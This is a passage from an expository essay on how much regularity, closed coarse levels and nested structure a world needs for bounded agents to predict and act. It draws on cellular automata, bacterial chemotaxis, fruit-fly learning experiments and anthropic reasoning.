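Sunehag also gives an example in which a formula replaces a long simulation without any averaging. In the cellular automaton called rule 102, a cell becomes 1 if it currently differs from its right-hand neighbour, and 0 if it doesn't. After two steps the influence of the middle cell cancels out, and the same thing happens at every power of two:

$$a_i(2^n) = a_i(0) \oplus a_{i+2^n}(0)$$

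The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two cells differ and 0 if they match. Simulating one cell's value after 1,048,576 steps would take about 550 billion updates, but the formula uses only two cells from the starting row.

Rule 102 has a series of nested levels, although it looks like a counterexample because the formula refers to individual cells at the finest level. The formula also implies that if someone keeps only every 1,048,576th cell, and looks at them only every 1,048,576 steps, those cells follow rule 102 among themselves. That passes Israeli and Goldenfeld's test for a coarse description with its own rule, as do spacings of two, four, eight and so on. These levels are hard to notice because the summary throws cells away instead of averaging them.

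A single wave is a better example of a flat world. If a signal rises and falls smoothly around zero every $T$ steps, its last two values determine the next one:

$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos(2\pi/T)\,x_t - x_{t-1}$$

With a period of 12 steps, the multiplier is about 1.732, so values of 0 and 0.5 are followed by 0.866 and then 1. Two pendulums joined by a stiff spring are a little more complicated, but four numbers still describe them fully. The pendulums affect each other too strongly for either to count as a separate subsystem, but an agent can still predict them well.

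In these cases the agent can store the entire microstate, so it doesn't need a summary. But the agent has to be outside the world it predicts, because anything able to store four numbers accurately and calculate with them has many more than four moving parts. A program that plays a simple game can meet this condition because its memory isn't part of the game, but an animal's memory is always part of the animal's world.

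Real signals that look like a single wave usually depend on one coarse level. Tide tables are made by adding a few dozen waves whose periods come mainly from the motions of the Sun and Moon. The height of the sea summarizes more than $10^{46}$ water molecules, so the forecast works only if that height can be predicted with almost no information about individual molecules. No further levels above it are required, which is good evidence that useful prediction can work without nesting.

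### How much structure is enough?

A level can cover only a small part of the world. In a world of a thousand quantities, 990 might change at random while ten follow a simple rule of their own. An agent can predict those ten and ignore the rest. Ignoring the rest is a coarse-graining, and the ten quantities form a closed level, so this world meets the argument's condition even though nearly all of it is random.

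The usefulness of such a pocket of predictability depends on how often an agent's choices involve it. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between two options and has to guess unless the choice depends on the pocket. If 2 per cent of its choices do, it will be right 51 per cent of the time instead of 50. Natural selection could favour the ability to predict on that basis, but only if the extra successes add more to the agent's fitness than the machinery for predicting takes away. The minimum amount of structure therefore depends on how much that machinery reduces fitness.

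The pocket also has to be reasonably well sealed. If something outside disturbs it in 1 per cent of steps, it has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten steps undisturbed, but only a 37 per cent chance of going 100. An agent there could react and make short plans, but most of its long plans would fail.

Finding the pocket may be harder than using it. A thousand quantities form 499,500 pairs, which an agent could check one by one, but about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ groups of ten. If the rule connects all ten quantities and produces no pattern in any smaller group, the agent will probably never find it without a much cleverer method. So the pocket needs some simple patterns that help the agent find the harder ones, as Yudkowsky suggested for the world in general.

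An agent that lives in such a world must also have its body and memory in a predictable part of it, or it couldn't rely on its memories long enough to use them.

### Agents that only react

Step 3 of the argument is that an agent has to predict the results of its actions, but many living things seem to manage without doing so. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. If the concentration of food has been rising over the last few seconds, it waits longer before tumbling. This is enough to bring it to food without a map or plan.

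The bacterium still depends on a coarse regularity. Concentration is an average over many molecules, and following it works only because a rise over the last few seconds usually means more food ahead. If food molecules were scattered with no gradient, the same behaviour would achieve nothing. Natural selection has built the regularity into the bacterium's chemistry, so the bacterium doesn't have to represent it.

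But a reaction can work under a weaker condition than closure. Some moths dive erratically when they hear a bat. The moth can't predict where the bat will be a second later, and perhaps nothing it could sense would let it. The dive works because diving is a good choice in nearly every situation where a moth hears a bat. This resembles the looser test for merging states, which compares only how good each action is.

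So step 3 is too strong as a claim about every successful agent. It is much more plausible for an agent with many goals, because Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of long tasks, its choices contain a model of its environment. A moth that had to find its way to any named place, for example, would need to do more than dive.

An even simpler case is a world in which pulling the left-hand lever always produces food and everything else is random. An agent that always pulls that lever does perfectly well. It needs no layered structure, but few people would call it intelligent.

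### Can a world be too regular?

The lever world is too simple for intelligence to be useful. If one response always works, a brain that considers alternatives wastes energy. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Naturalism and teleology*, a chapter from a book first published in 1996, calls the general idea the *environmental complexity thesis*, which says that the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with complexity in its environment.

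There is some evidence for this even in organisms without brains. Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, notes that microbiologists treat the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as an indicator of how complex its surroundings are. Lyon adds that the number isn't always a reliable guide to how complex the bacterium's behaviour is.

Complexity alone doesn't make learning useful, because an environment that changes completely at random is very complex and impossible to learn about. In a 1991 model, the ecologist David Stephens separated predictability within a lifetime from predictability between generations. Learning helps when conditions differ between generations but stay fairly steady within each lifetime. When parents and offspring face the same conditions, natural selection can build in the right response without learning, and if conditions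 change from moment to moment, experience is out of date before an animal can use it.

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, divided the problem differently. Let $p$ be the chance that the usual best action is best this time, and let $r$ be the chance that an animal's experience points to the right action. When experience contradicts the usual choice, the animal should follow experience only if

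$$(1-p)\,r > p\,(1-r), \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad r > p$$

For example, suppose that laying eggs on orange is right 90 per cent of the time and experience is right 80 per cent of the time. When experience points to pineapple, orange is still the better choice 69 per cent of the time, so the fly should ignore its experience even though it is informative.

They tested this by breeding fruit flies, using a method described in *Transcriptomics of learning* (Iturralde, 2018). Female flies first encountered orange or pineapple jelly paired with quinine, which is bitter, and then chose which of the two flavours to lay their eggs on. The experimenters raised the next generation only from eggs laid on the "right" flavour. They varied how often each flavour was right, which determined how well a fixed preference would work. They also varied how often the quinine marked the wrong flavour,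 which determined how far a fly could trust its experience.

In the dissertation *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap (cited as Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) found that the combination of these two quantities determined whether learning or non-learning had evolved after 30 generations. *Associative Learning in Insects*, by Hollis and Guillette, reports that learning emerged only where experience was more reliable than a fixed behaviour, as the inequality predicts. A later, fuller test used nine combinations of the two quantities, with 12 populations for each. Iturralde tested flies from populations that had evolved better learning on a different task, avoiding an unfamiliar smell in a maze. They learned this better than the control flies too, so their improvement was not limited to choosing fruit.

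Selection can also affect what animals learn about. Dunlap-Lehtilä's second experiment varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies from worlds with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from worlds with reliable colours did the opposite. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* describes a similar bias in rats, which readily connect a stomach illness with a taste, but not with a light or a sound.

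Hollis and Guillette doubt that such experiments explain where learning came from. If learning evolved only under special conditions, some insects should lack it, yet associative learning is found throughout the insects. They found it even in antlion larvae, which wait for prey to come to them. They suggest that any nervous system can learn, and that models like Dunlap and Stephens's describe when selection overrides this ability. This fits the fly experiments, because those flies could already learn at the start. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, add that the learned and innate parts of one behaviour can affect each other's evolution, so treating a behaviour as simply learned or innate leaves out this interaction.

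These results are good evidence that intelligence is most useful between complete order and complete disorder, but not that it needs layered structure. The flies needed a fact that changed (which fruit was safe) and a stable rule for discovering it (bitterness means danger), and a world without layers could provide both.

A physical environment too regular to reward intelligence might come to reward it once it contains other organisms, because organisms can make one another's worlds less predictable. Sunehag mentions experiments in which viruses accumulated genetic changes faster when the bacteria they infected were also evolving than when the bacteria stayed the same.

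### Does the existence of observers explain the regularity?

If bounded agents need a partly predictable world, perhaps it is no surprise that people live in one. This is an *anthropic argument*, which takes into account that only certain places could contain anybody to observe them. Milewski's argument about separable worlds is of this kind. In outline:

1. An observer is a coarse pattern. A person remains the same person while the atoms in their body move around and are gradually replaced.
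2. Such a pattern can last only where coarse patterns of that kind persist and affect one another in dependable ways.
3. So every lasting observer will find that its surroundings have had at least some closed levels.

If observers can exist only where there is order, that explains why no one sees only noise. But it removes the surprise only if there are many worlds or regions, some orderly and some not. Living on a planet with liquid water isn't surprising, because there are a great many planets, most of them presumably without observers. If there were only one planet, its water would still need an explanation. The physics of averages and symmetry is also still needed to explain how an orderly region works.

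Nor does it predict that the order will continue. Compare a world that stays regular forever, $W_1$, with a world that is identical until midnight tonight and then turns to noise, $W_2$. Let $O$ be the fact that observers exist now. This fact is certain in both worlds, so

$$\frac{P(W_1 \mid O)}{P(W_2 \mid O)} = \frac{P(O \mid W_1)}{P(O \mid W_2)} \cdot \frac{P(W_1)}{P(W_2)} = \frac{P(W_1)}{P(W_2)}$$

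The existence of observers does not change the odds. One disputed version of anthropic reasoning even favours the world that ends at midnight. In this version, people reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live, and they are more likely to be among those alive before midnight if nobody lives afterwards.

Solomonoff's weights do favour a world whose laws continue to hold. A program that needs 30 extra bits to specify when the laws stop has about a billion times less weight. However, this difference comes from the decision to prefer short programs, not from the existence of observers. Someone who doubts that the future will resemble the past could also doubt that preference.

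The argument also supports few conclusions about parts of the world that observers don't depend on. People need chemistry to be dependable, for example, but they could exist even if nobody could forecast share prices. Suppose there are ten independent domains, each with an even chance of being orderly, and observers need three particular ones to be orderly. Observers will find 6.5 orderly domains on average, compared with 5 in a randomly chosen world. Only one in 128 worlds with observers will be orderly in all ten.

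People see much more order than they need to exist. For example, light from distant galaxies contains the patterns of the same elements that physicists study in laboratories, and human life doesn't depend on this. A brain that formed by chance from drifting particles and lasted one second would need far less order than a universe full of galaxies. The anthropic argument can't explain the extra order, so the explanation probably lies in the laws of physics or the early state of the universe.

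### What each kind of agent needs

The three claims about the world's structure (some regularity, nearly closed levels and nested levels) have different answers for different agents.

| Kind of agent | Some regularity | Nearly closed levels | Nested levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited predictor, such as AIXI | Necessary | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| Outside agent that can store and compute its whole world | Necessary | Not necessary | Not necessary |
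| Reactive agent with one narrow goal | Necessary | Not always, if one action suits all the states it can't tell apart | Not necessary |
| Bounded agent that plans in a world larger than its memory | Necessary | At least one that matters to its goals | Not necessary in principle |
| Bounded agent that learns many long tasks from limited data | Necessary | Necessary for the parts of the world its tasks involve | Very helpful, but nobody has shown that it is necessary |

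The claim about closed levels is easiest to defend for planning agents, but partly because "level" is defined so broadly. Tracking only ten quantities counts as a level, and so does keeping every millionth cell. Almost any successful prediction by a small agent in a large world will therefore involve a level. The definition doesn't guarantee that the physical world has levels that agents can find easily and use for many purposes.

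Nesting may matter more for producing intelligent agents than for how they think. An agent placed ready-made in a world with only one useful coarse level might plan well there. But an agent that has to evolve is a complicated object and, like Hora's watches, would probably form much faster from nested stable parts. So in a world without nested structure, intelligence might work but be very unlikely to arise.
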